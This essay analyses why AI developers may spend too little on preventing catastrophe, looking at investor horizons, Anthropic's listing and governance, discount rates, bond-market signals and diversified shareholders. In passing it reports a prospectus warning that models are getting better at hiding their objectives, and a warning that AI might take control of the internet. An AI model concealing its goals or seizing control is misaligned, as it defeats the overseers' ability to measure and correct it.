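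The link was weaker where workers had more union representation, and where a company's insurance premiums for workplace injuries rose more steeply with claims. So companies under pressure to meet a forecast seem to economise less on safety when they have to pay for the injuries. But workplace injuries happen every year, and a manager can see within months that they are rising, whereas an AI developer that economised on catastrophe prevention would get no such warning.

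### The case that markets are patient

Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that short-termism does much harm. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017), he points out that critics have warned about it since around 1980. If they had been right, American companies would have been less profitable decades later, but profits were close to record highs. Venture capital funds should also have earned exceptional returns by backing the good long-term projects that listed companies passed up, but their returns had been ordinary for years.

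Mark Roe, a Harvard law professor, adds in *Missing the Target* (2022) that American companies had been spending more on research and that investors gave some of their highest valuations to technology companies whose profits lay far in the future.

AI is a strong example for Kaplan and Roe. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors still bought its shares in November at a $1.5 trillion valuation, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, even though Anthropic expects to pay no dividends in the foreseeable future. Most of the value they paid for has to come from profits many years away.

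Investors with this patience can still neglect catastrophe, because they are waiting for future profit. An investor who waits ten years for a data centre to pay off eventually receives the money, but if a safety programme prevents a $20 trillion loss after ten years, the investor gains at most the part of that loss that would have fallen on the company. Roe similarly argues that companies pollute mainly because other people bear the cost, and that a longer horizon wouldn't change this.

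Investors' patience can increase or reduce safety. Investors who look further ahead put a higher value on a developer, so it has more to lose and more reason to spend on safety. But they also put a higher value on the decades of profit that might go to the winner of the race, which makes falling behind more expensive.

### How developers pay for growth

Until recently the leading independent developers relied on private investors. Venture capital funds typically last about ten years and have to return money to their own investors by the end, so they need to sell their stakes through a stock-market listing, a takeover or a private share sale. Their horizon is therefore shorter than a founder's might be, but longer than the quarterly targets in the survey.

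Owning shares can also shorten employees' horizons. Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on 19 November, the first day of trading. The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders have to keep the rest for up to 180 days, and the co-founders for up to a year. An employee who plans to sell in May has a financial reason to want a successful product launch in April. But an employee who has already sold some shares can better afford to resign or to object to an unsafe release.

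Debts and long contracts make it harder for a developer to delay a product, because payments fall due whether or not the product is ready. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. A developer that stopped releasing models for a year would soon have little new to sell but would still owe these payments.

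Anthropic could survive such a pause for now. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale and a private placement raised about $105 billion more. The total is more than three times the coming year's commitments. Some of the new money came from the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC, which have their own reasons to want Anthropic to keep expanding.

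Anthropic's value also reacts strongly to short-term news. Yeni Şafak reports that estimates of it fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, as quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%. On the first day of trading, it returned to around $2 trillion. Other news probably contributed to these changes, but a company whose value can move by $500 billion in three months has a reason to avoid a disappointing quarter, especially if it pays staff in shares and may need to sell more of them.

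### Who can overrule the shareholders

Anthropic designed its ownership to limit this pressure. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so public shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), this arrangement ends about three years after the number of remaining founders falls below three. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

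In Stein's model, secure control should reduce the weight managers give to today's share price, since nobody can buy the company or replace them when the price falls. It doesn't make them take other people's losses into account. Founders with secure control can spend more on safety than shareholders would like, but they can just as easily take more risk.

Anthropic's legal form addresses other people's losses more directly. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that this duty could lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

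The duty allows directors to spend money on protecting outsiders, such as people an AI accident might harm, but outsiders can't enforce it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance shareholders' interests with those of outsiders. Directors also have wide discretion over what counts as balanced.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives some power to people without a financial stake. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as independent experts in fields such as AI safety and public policy. The trust elects four of the seven directors, so in principle its appointees could insist on more safety spending or replace the chief executive.

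The trust's practical influence is uncertain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The Los Angeles Times columnist finds it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided the founders had lost their commitment to safety and tried to correct them.

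On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Mowshowitz, however, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. The delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model supports Amodei, but it is short. Holding back a finished model for several quarters while rivals released theirs would be a harder test.

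### What Anthropic told investors

Besides its general warning about existential risk, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It said its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline because they are getting better at hiding their objectives. Nolan also quotes its warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

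Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could hurt the company by damaging the industry's reputation and leading to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors*. Its shareholders therefore have a financial interest in the safety of rival developers' AI as well as Anthropic's.

Anthropic warned that its safety precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". Investors therefore know of this risk, but they can't tell from such a warning whether a weak quarter came from extra testing or from a worse product, and Stein's model depends on this uncertainty. Reporting spending on catastrophe prevention separately would help, though a developer could inflate the figure by relabelling ordinary product work.

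Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a management professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that investors would be paying for a race towards more autonomous AI even though Anthropic admits that safety might not keep up.

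Even a completely frank prospectus would cover only part of the social loss. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for AI. That document could inform voters and regulators, but shareholders who read it would learn more about losses that they mostly don't bear.

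OpenAI plans to delay its own listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak. It doesn't appear to have published a prospectus, so investors can't yet compare how the two companies describe the danger.

### If the danger is close

Short horizons matter most when a loss is far away. Suppose the managers of the $1 trillion developer ignore anything more than three years away. If the catastrophe in the example could not happen for ten years, they would spend nothing to prevent it. If it could happen next year, they would count their owners' full $1 trillion loss and spend $3.5 billion.

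Many people in the industry think the danger is close. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within as little as six months to a year, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet, Boston 25 News reports. Anthropic's co-founders may have to keep their shares until November 2027, so they would probably still own them if a disaster came that soon. Employees who can sell earlier might avoid part of the financial loss if they sold before the disaster.

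The pressure to report good quarterly results would remain, since investors still couldn't see what a developer had cut. But even people with short horizons would have reason to care about a catastrophe expected within a year or two. Even then, a developer that fully counted its own losses would spend much less on safety than society would choose.

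## Company discount rates, social discount rates and market prices

A discount rate reduces the value of each future year a little more than the one before, whereas managers who look only three years ahead count losses within that period in full and ignore any that come later. A company that discounts can therefore plan decades ahead and still give very little weight to the distant years. At a rate of 15%, it values $1 million due next year at about $870,000 today, and $1 million due in 30 years at about $15,000.

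The present value of a sum due in t years is that sum divided by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. Companies usually choose a much higher r than governments, so a company and a government could agree on the probability and cost of a catastrophe and still disagree on how much to spend now to prevent it.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists often explain society's discount rate with a formula based on work that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, published in 1928:

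r = δ + η × g

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η (eta), written as γ in the earlier formulas, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1. In 35 years people will be twice as rich, so an extra dollar then will do half as much good as one now and is worth 50 cents today. Discounting at 2% for 35 years also gives 50 cents.

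The other term, δ (delta), is pure time preference. It discounts a benefit because it comes later, even if the people who receive it are no richer than people today. With δ at 0.5%, the rate in the example becomes 2.5%.

Another approach bases the discount rate on the return on safe bonds, which is what society could earn by investing the money elsewhere. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023) started from 30 years of ten-year government bond yields, which averaged 1.7% after inflation. It then switched to a different measure of inflation, which raised the rate to 2%.

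Experts recommend a similar rate. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked about 200 academics who had published on discounting what rate governments should use for projects that affect later generations. The median answer was 2% after inflation. Answers ranged from 0% to 10%, but 92% of the experts would accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

Official rates are mostly higher. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells British officials to discount at 3.5%, falling to 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75. The *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent report by Freeman and Groom for the Treasury, breaks the 3.5% into 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth and 1% for a term called L. L allows for the chance of a catastrophe so severe that a project's benefits never arrive.

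The American government adopted a 2% discount rate for judging regulations in 2023, but rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and returned to its 2003 guidance. The 2003 guidance uses rates of 3% and 7%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. In April 2025 the government also replaced its 2023 guidance on federal programmes with the 1992 version, as Vought (2025) announced in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*.

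Differences in discount rates matter most over long periods. A benefit of $1,000 in 100 years is worth $138 today at 2% and about $1 at 7%. Uncertainty about the right rate is a reason to use a lower one for the distant future. If the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the $1,000 is worth either $370 or $8 today. The average of these values, $189, corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.7%, which is below the 3% average of the two rates.

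### The returns companies demand

A company's hurdle rate is the lowest return it will accept on a project. Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion on safety today and save its owners an expected $3 billion ten years from now. That is a return of about 11.6% a year, which is enough if the hurdle rate is 10% but too little if it is 15%.

Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected hurdle rates from 74,000 paragraphs of transcripts of conference calls between managers and financial analysts from 2002 to 2021. The hurdle rates they recorded, from 1,284 companies, averaged 15.7%. Companies put their cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require, at 8.4% on average. In 2014, for example, the software company Intuit gave its cost of capital as 9% to 9.5% and its hurdle rate as 15%.

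Part of this gap arises because many companies leave some head-office costs out of a project's forecast and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. Among companies that Gormsen and Huber identified as counting all these costs, the average hurdle rate was 11.5%. Companies are also slow to lower their hurdle rates when capital becomes cheaper. Gormsen and Huber's *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment* (2025) reports that the gap in the United States widened from 3 percentage points in 2002 to 5 in 2020.

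Companies may also use high discount rates because they are short of managers and skilled staff. An earlier survey, *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?* (Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues, 2016), found that finance chiefs used rates about twice their companies' cost of capital. Mante's summary (2017) gives the average rate as 15.1% and notes that the companies adding the largest premiums generally had plenty of cash. They seemed to lack staff, and to turn down profitable projects to keep the people they had free for better ones. An AI developer could be in the same position if the researchers who might prevent a distant catastrophe could also improve next year's model.

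Most companies use a single discount rate for all their projects. Drupp and colleagues explain that, in finance theory, spending that pays off when the rest of the economy does badly warrants a lower rate. A backup system that limited the damage from an AI disaster would qualify, but a company with a single rate would apply the same rate to it as to any new product.

None of these studies covers what AI developers spend on safety. High hurdle rates favour capability over safety when the new capability starts earning money within months and the safety work prevents a loss years away. They do not necessarily do so otherwise, because they also discourage investment in data centres.

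### A catastrophe ten years away

Suppose the catastrophe in the $1 trillion developer example can happen only ten years from now, but the safety spending has to come now. A developer that discounts at 15% values its owners' $1 trillion loss at $247 billion. The first dollar of safety spending would save it only 49 cents, so it spends nothing. Society discounts its $20 trillion loss at 2%, to $16.4 trillion, and should still spend about $17.5 billion.

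The developer differs from society in both its discount rate and the loss it counts. The table separates the two.

| Loss counted | Safety spending when discounting at 2% | Safety spending when discounting at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $2.5 billion | Nothing |
| $20 trillion | $17.5 billion | $11.5 billion |

A developer that used society's discount rate would still spend $15 billion too little, because it counts only a twentieth of the loss. If it counted everyone's losses but used the higher company rate, it would spend $6 billion too little. On this curve, the higher rate lowers spending by about $0.6 billion for each year until the catastrophe, as long as the developer still spends something. The higher rate would therefore lower spending more than the uncounted losses do only if the catastrophe were more than 25 years away.

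If the catastrophe could happen in two years, the developer would spend about $2.1 billion and society $18.2 billion. Discounting at 2% would raise the developer's spending only to $3.3 billion. The discount rate therefore matters less as the danger gets closer, while the gap between the developer's losses and society's stays the same.

The choice between official rates also matters little when the catastrophe is ten years away, since even a government that discounted at 7% would want $15.1 billion of safety spending. If the catastrophe were a century away, a 2% rate would justify spending $8.5 billion, while a 7% rate would justify none.

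The comparison slightly exaggerates the developer's impatience, because companies' hurdle rates include inflation and the social rates do not. If inflation is 2%, a 15% hurdle rate is about 12.7% in real terms. At that rate the developer would still spend nothing to guard against a catastrophe ten years away, and would spend $2.3 billion to guard against one two years away.

A more serious objection is that a developer worth $1 trillion today may have much more to lose in ten years. If its investors require a return of 15% a year and receive no dividends, they must expect their shares to be worth about $4 trillion by then. Discounted at 15% a year, that future loss is equivalent to losing $1 trillion now, so the developer should spend the same $3.5 billion as in the original example.

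For a company like this, the damage comes from managers using a higher discount rate than their investors do. If investors require 8.4%, they expect the shares to be worth $2.2 trillion in ten years. Managers who discount that at 15% value it at about $550 billion and spend $0.5 billion on safety, while those who use 11.5% spend $2.1 billion. Anthropic plans no dividends for now, so this version probably describes it better than the one in which the stake stays at $1 trillion.

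### When more danger means less patience

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner found in 2025 that a higher risk of extinction can reduce investment in safety, because people who may not be alive to enjoy the future have less reason to invest in it. As Tan summarises their result, the higher risk raises discount rates and so reduces investment in projects that would lower the risk.

Suppose people discount their future wellbeing by 1% a year and face a constant yearly risk of extinction. If each year of life is equally good, the whole future is worth 1 ÷ (1% + yearly risk) years of life today.

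| Yearly risk of extinction | Value of the future | Gain from cutting the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points | Gain from ending the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 years | 2.6 years | 50 years |
| 9% | 10 years | 0.1 years | 90 years |

When the risk is 9%, a small reduction is worth very little because something else will probably end the future soon anyway. Eliminating the risk, however, is worth more than it was at 1%. In a very dangerous world, the case for modest safety measures is therefore weaker, and the case for anything that could remove most of the danger at once is stronger.

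According to Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture, Growiec and Prettner found that even an unlikely catastrophe could justify substantial investment in safety. In some versions of their model, people would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

The calculation also has to separate the risk being prevented from other risks. A government deciding whether to build a bridge can reasonably discount the benefits for the chance that a catastrophe destroys it. But if the government is deciding whether to prevent that catastrophe, discounting the benefits of prevention for the chance that the catastrophe happens would treat the danger as a reason not to act. Jones avoids this by treating AI risk separately and letting only other extinction risks affect the discount rate, which is about 1% a year in his model.

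### Discounting future lives

The growth term in the Ramsey rule is a good reason to discount money but not lives, because lives do not lose value as people get richer. Valuing future lives less requires pure time preference or some other argument.

Discounting lives at the rates people use for money leads to strange results. Leigh points out that at 5% a year, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. At 2% it is worth about 20,000, and at 0.5% about 12.

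Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to value people's wellbeing less because they live later. In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues also put the survey's questions to 29 philosophers. Of those who answered on pure time preference, 64% chose zero, compared with 25% of the economists. The philosophers' figure comes from a very small group, since only 15 of the 29 gave any numbers. The two professions agreed on the overall discount rate, and all but one of the philosophers would accept 2%.

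Some of the experts defended a positive rate. One philosopher argued that we may care more about people close to us, as parents do about their children. An economist thought governments should give some weight to the impatience people show. A rate of zero can also require enormous sacrifices, because anything saved today could benefit an unlimited number of later generations. The most common reason for a positive rate was the risk of extinction, which one economist put at about 0.2% a year. Discounting for that risk still treats future people as equals and allows only for the chance that they will never exist.

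Some philosophers doubt that preventing people from existing harms them. Leigh describes two views that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished. On the total view, a future with more happy people is better, so extinction destroys the value of every good life that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off. Extinction is then terrible for those who die in it, but the loss does not include later generations, so someone who holds this view does not need a discount rate for those lives.

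The estimate of society's loss could change by a factor of thousands depending on how the dispute is resolved. On the example's curve, multiplying that loss by 1,000 would raise the best level of safety spending for society by about $35 billion but would not change the developer's own choice.

### Whether bond markets price extinction

Market prices can reveal how likely investors think most disasters are. An insurer can buy a contract that pays out after a hurricane, for example, and the contract's price shows roughly how worried investors are. No such contract can work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. An investor who sold shares in AI developers because they expected extinction would be no better off for having been right.

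People can bet indirectly on human extinction by borrowing. Somebody who borrows $100,000 for 30 years at 2% and spends the money now will owe about $181,000 at the end. But if they think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct by then, they expect to repay only about $91,000. If many people thought like this, they would borrow more and save less, and interest rates would rise.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish build on this idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They argue that real (after-inflation) interest rates should rise if people expect AI either to cause extinction or to make everyone rich. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, which is the growth term in the Ramsey rule. In data from many countries, they find that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. When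 they first published the argument in January 2023, long-term rates were low, so they concluded that investors expected neither outcome within 30 years.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how US bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth, or thought extreme outcomes, whether extinction or extraordinary wealth, had become less likely.

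Yields respond to the difference between a release and what investors had expected, so even a very capable model can disappoint them and make transformative AI seem further away. Other economic news also moves yields over several weeks, and there were few major releases. The sample also ends before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed investors' views of the danger.

The risk of extinction raises interest rates, but the risk of an AI disaster that left survivors poorer would lower them, because people who fear poverty save more and accept lower returns on safe bonds. Low yields therefore do not show that investors consider AI safe. Drupp and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such a disaster risk on interest rates, based on work by the economists Robert Barro and Christian Gollier. The figures below use this formula with pure time preference set to zero and η set to 2, and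 add the chance of extinction to the rate.

| What investors expect | Safe real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2% a year | 4.0% |
| The same, with a 1% yearly chance of extinction | 5.0% |
| The same, with a 1% yearly chance of losing half of all consumption | 0.9% |
| The same, with both dangers | 1.9% |
| Steady growth of 10% a year | 20% |

Investors who feared both disasters would accept a lower rate than investors who feared neither. Someone who saw only the 1.9% could easily conclude that nobody was worried.

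The risk may also be too small to see in bond yields. A 1% chance of extinction spread over the next ten years would raise yields by only about 0.1 percentage points, and ordinary news can move them that much in a day. If investors accepted Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% and expected the danger within ten years, yields should be about 1 to 3 percentage points higher than otherwise. If yields had not risen that much, it would be some evidence that investors do not accept the estimate, but they may also be badly informed or unable to borrow enough to act on their beliefs.

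High yields would be just as hard to interpret. Yields can rise because governments borrow more, companies need money for data centres, or investors expect AI to make the economy grow quickly.

Even if bond markets priced extinction risk correctly, they would not make developers safer. The resulting higher interest rates would raise costs for careful and careless developers alike, as a tax on GPUs would, and would give both more reason to discount a distant catastrophe.

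## Investors who own a slice of the whole economy

In the example of the $1 trillion developer, its owners bear only a twentieth of the cost of a catastrophe. But many of them also own shares in banks, hospitals and retailers, which a catastrophe would damage. A pension fund with a stake in nearly every company could lose far more on its other shares than on the developer, so it may want the developer to be more careful than the developer's own profits would justify.

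A universal owner is an investor so diversified that its returns depend mainly on how the whole economy does. It therefore bears part of the harm one company does to others. James Hawley and Andrew Williams described such investors in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). The usual examples are large pension funds, sovereign wealth funds (which invest on behalf of a state) and the managers of index funds, which buy shares in every company on a published list such as the S&P 500.

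### When a shareholder should turn down profit

The lawyer Madison Condon argues in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2021) that a diversified shareholder should want a company to give up profit if the shareholder's other holdings would gain more than the shareholder loses on that company. In her example, the asset manager BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, and their share prices fall by 20%. BlackRock's portfolio loses $6.3 billion on the two companies but avoids $9.7 billion of climate damage, according to a standard climate model. But if other oil producers offset more than about a third of the cuts by producing more, the portfolio would lose money.

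Suppose all listed shares are worth $100 trillion, including $1 trillion for one AI developer. A new project would add $100 billion to the developer's value but might cause a disaster that halves the value of every company. Someone who owned every share would risk $50 trillion to gain $100 billion, and should reject the project if the probability of disaster is above 0.2%. Someone who owned only the developer would risk $500 billion for the same gain, and would accept a probability of up to about 20%.

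Investors who hold more of the developer than its share of the market fall between the two.

| Share of the investor's money in the developer | Gain from the project, as a share of the portfolio | Highest probability of disaster the investor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (owns every share) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% | 2% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 20% |

Universal owners also receive some of the benefits that a developer cannot charge for. If the project made other companies worth $900 billion more, an investor who owned every share in the economy would accept a probability of catastrophe of up to 2% instead of 0.2%. Such an investor could want a developer to build more AI and also to make it safer.

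Owning several developers also removes much of the reason to race, because the investor profits whoever wins. In Tan's example, an investor who owned both rivals would wait until AGI was worth $278 billion, instead of going ahead at $56 billion. Condon cites studies finding that managers' pay depends less on beating rivals when competing companies share more owners.

### What the portfolio leaves out

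If the disaster in the example were human extinction, all shares would become worthless, and the owner of every share would accept a risk of up to 0.1% for a gain of $100 billion. On Jones's figures, Americans alone would pay $3.4 trillion to avoid a risk of that size. The universal owner would still approve the project, because the value of a portfolio includes people's savings but not their lives. This limit is far better than the 10% risk of extinction that the developer's sole owner would accept, but it leaves most of the externality in place.

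A portfolio of shares also omits houses, family businesses and public property. It includes companies' future profits, but not the wellbeing of people not yet born. Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, makes a similar objection about climate change. He examined BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds and found that the companies they held earned only 8% of their revenues in India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, where 52% of the world's people live.

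A portfolio can gain from something that hurts people. Tallarita warns that index funds would support climate policies that protected large companies at the expense of consumers. Similarly, an AI system that transferred income from workers to listed companies could raise share prices without making society richer.

He also thinks that the stock market discounts the future too heavily. A fund that owned 1% of the economy would pay about $2 billion in 2023 to prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2100 if it discounted at 2%, but only $55 million at 7%, which is closer to what shareholders expect to earn. This objection is much weaker if an AI catastrophe is near. To prevent the same damage ten years away, the fund would pay $8.2 billion at 2% and $5.1 billion at 7%.

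### What fund managers gain by acting

Most people who own index funds leave shareholder voting to the fund managers. *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) reports that the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, vote about 25% of the shares in S&P 500 companies, and estimates that this could reach 40% within two decades.

Such managers have good reasons to use their votes well. They have large stakes, and they can't sell a company's shares while it remains in the index, so they have a long-term interest in how it behaves. But the gains from voting well go mainly to their clients. A manager typically charges a small percentage of the assets it manages and gets no bonus for raising their value, as Shareholder Forum's *Index Fund Stewardship* (2018) explains.

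Suppose listed companies would bear $5 trillion of the $20 trillion loss in the example of the $1 trillion developer. Their shareholders together would want the developer to spend $11.5 billion on safety instead of $3.5 billion. The extra $8 billion would reduce their expected losses by $20 billion, leaving them $12 billion better off. If a manager's funds owned 5% of every company, its clients would gain $600 million of that. At a fee of 0.1% a year, the manager would earn an extra $600,000 a year, which might pay for a few specialists but not for a long fight with a trillion-dollar company.

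Bebchuk and Hirst argue that index fund managers spend too little on stewardship (monitoring companies, voting and talking to executives) because rivals whose funds track the same index would gain just as much without doing anything. They found that the three largest managers spent a negligible part of their fee income on stewardship and had no private contact with most of the companies in their portfolios.

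Fund managers also have reasons to avoid offending company executives. They may want the company's business, and a manager that owns more than 5% of a company's shares can take on extra legal duties by opposing its executives. The largest managers also risk a political backlash if they seem too powerful. Still, some may act out of a sense of duty or to protect their reputation, and Bebchuk and Hirst think index funds oversee companies substantially better than millions of small shareholders would.

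The problem with fees doesn't apply to a fund that invests its own money. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so its part of the $12 billion gain would be $180 million. That could justify a serious campaign, although the fund would pay the whole cost while every other shareholder also benefited.

### Whether shareholders can make developers listen

An investor who wants more caution may not have the votes to get it. Tallarita looked at 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad share index. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, insiders owned more than 20% of the shares in 94% of the companies. *Controlling Externalities* provides evidence that index funds concentrate their environmental efforts in countries where companies have dispersed owners, so they seem to do least where one shareholder has control.

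AI developers are often in the same position. Anthropic's founders can outvote its public shareholders on most matters, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares yet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance*, a report on two roundtables with investors, focuses on listed shares because most participants worked with them. Universal owners might have more influence over Microsoft and Nvidia, which have no controlling shareholder and supply developers with computing power or chips.

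Stopping one developer may also achieve little if others carry on. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a developer outside the portfolio would build the same dangerous system anyway. Rejecting the project would then remove only a tenth of the risk, and the owner of every share would accept up to a 2% chance of disaster instead of 0.2%.

The law creates further obstacles. Directors owe duties to their own company, so they could be sued for sacrificing its profits to help its shareholders' other investments. Anthropic's legal form gives its directors more room to protect outsiders, but most companies lack it. Fund managers owe a duty to the clients of each fund, so they face a conflict if a measure that helps their broad funds would hurt their technology fund, whose clients chose to bet on AI. Condon notes that many pension funds avoid this conflict because all their members share the same portfolio.

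Antitrust law is already an obstacle to deals between developers, and it could also stop their shareholders from arranging a slowdown. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shareholdings to cut coal production and raise prices. The three firms denied this, and in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Investors who tried to coordinate a slowdown in AI could expect similar claims.

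### Whether they want restraint

Universal owners may not want developers to slow down. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) cites a survey of 800 institutional investors, managing over $17 trillion, in which 96% said they were actively investing in AI-related opportunities. Three-quarters expected AI to bring a "profound increase in economic productivity" over the next decade. These investors may also want AI to be safe, but they would have a lot to lose from a slowdown.

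A policy that raises the value of the whole market can still lose money for investors whose portfolios differ from the market. Writing about climate policy in ProMarket (2022), Tallarita imagined a measure that would cost oil companies $1 trillion and make all other listed companies $1.3 trillion more valuable. Investors as a whole would gain $300 billion, but many index funds could still lose because each holds only part of the market.

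To apply the same figures to AI, suppose AI companies are worth $20 trillion and all others $80 trillion. A safety measure that cost AI companies $1 trillion and added $1.3 trillion to the value of the others would lower AI shares by 5% and raise the rest by about 1.6%. Any fund with more than about a quarter of its money in AI companies would lose money. Seven large technology companies, most of them heavy investors in AI, made up about a third of the S&P 500 in 2025. If all seven count as AI companies, a fund tracking that index would lose about 0.6%, even though an investor who owned every share of every company would gain 0.3%.

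When AI developers list their shares on the stock market, many portfolios will include them. An index fund has to buy a developer's shares once the developer joins its index. Many indices count only the shares that the public can trade, so a newly listed developer may have a small weight at first. A fund with a small holding would gain little from the developer's growth and could lose much from an accident, but it also has few votes. As its holding grows, the fund gains influence over the developer and a larger interest in the developer's profits.

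Some politicians want to make every citizen a part-owner of AI companies. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) describes a plan, favoured by the Trump administration and OpenAI, under which the companies would voluntarily donate shares to a public fund. Industry sources expected a stake of 1% to 5%. A 5% stake in a $1 trillion developer would be worth about $150 per American. Jones thinks each would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of extinction, so the stake is far too small to make citizens want a dangerous project. But a government short of money might become more reluctant to regulate companies it partly owned.

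### What these investors have done

The best evidence that universal owners can reduce an externality comes from climate change. In *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (2021), José Azar, Miguel Duro, Igor Kadach and Gaizka Ormazabal found that the three largest index fund managers concentrated their efforts on large companies with high emissions in which they had a significant stake. Companies in which the three owned more tended to emit less afterwards, and this link grew stronger in later years, as the managers made public commitments on the subject.

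This fits Condon's argument, but the managers may have had other motives. An investor who expects governments to restrict emissions has reason to want an oil company to prepare, even if the investor owns nothing else. Tallarita points out that this investor would be protecting that company's value, not the whole portfolio's. Condon replies that if emissions targets were good for the companies themselves, investors with concentrated holdings should favour them too, but these investors appear to support climate resolutions less than diversified investors do.

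Climate campaigns at least attracted many votes. In 2017, shareholders put forward 18 proposals asking fossil fuel and utility companies to report how they would cope with limits on global warming. The proposals averaged 41% support, according to Condon, and three passed. By 2019, 360 investors with $34 trillion had joined Climate Action 100+, a group that presses companies to cut emissions. But State Street and JPMorgan's fund business left in 2024, which suggests that such commitments can weaken under political pressure.

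Shareholders have had less success with AI. In February 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple supported a proposal asking the company to report on its use of AI and the ethical guidelines it followed. Norway's fund backed the proposal, which came from a trade union federation concerned about issues such as discrimination and job losses. *Meta's AGM and the ceiling of stewardship* (2026), from the trade newsletter Universal Asset Owners, reports that every proposal on AI governance failed at Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, and that even the world's largest fund could not change the result. Zuckerberg opposed the proposals, and the other shareholders could not have outvoted him even if they had all voted together.

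A second briefing from the same publisher, *The Universal Owner* (2026), calls AI the biggest theme in shareholder votes at the largest companies, and the most reliably defeated. It says AI spending is also changing investors' bond portfolios. Funds that lend to technology companies have another reason to care whether those companies survive, but bonds carry no vote at the annual meeting.

In 2023, Norway's fund said that boards of companies that develop or use AI should take responsibility for it, and that the companies should explain how their systems work and manage the risks properly. These general standards of good management could help prevent a catastrophe, but a company could meet them without accepting any limit on how dangerous its models become.

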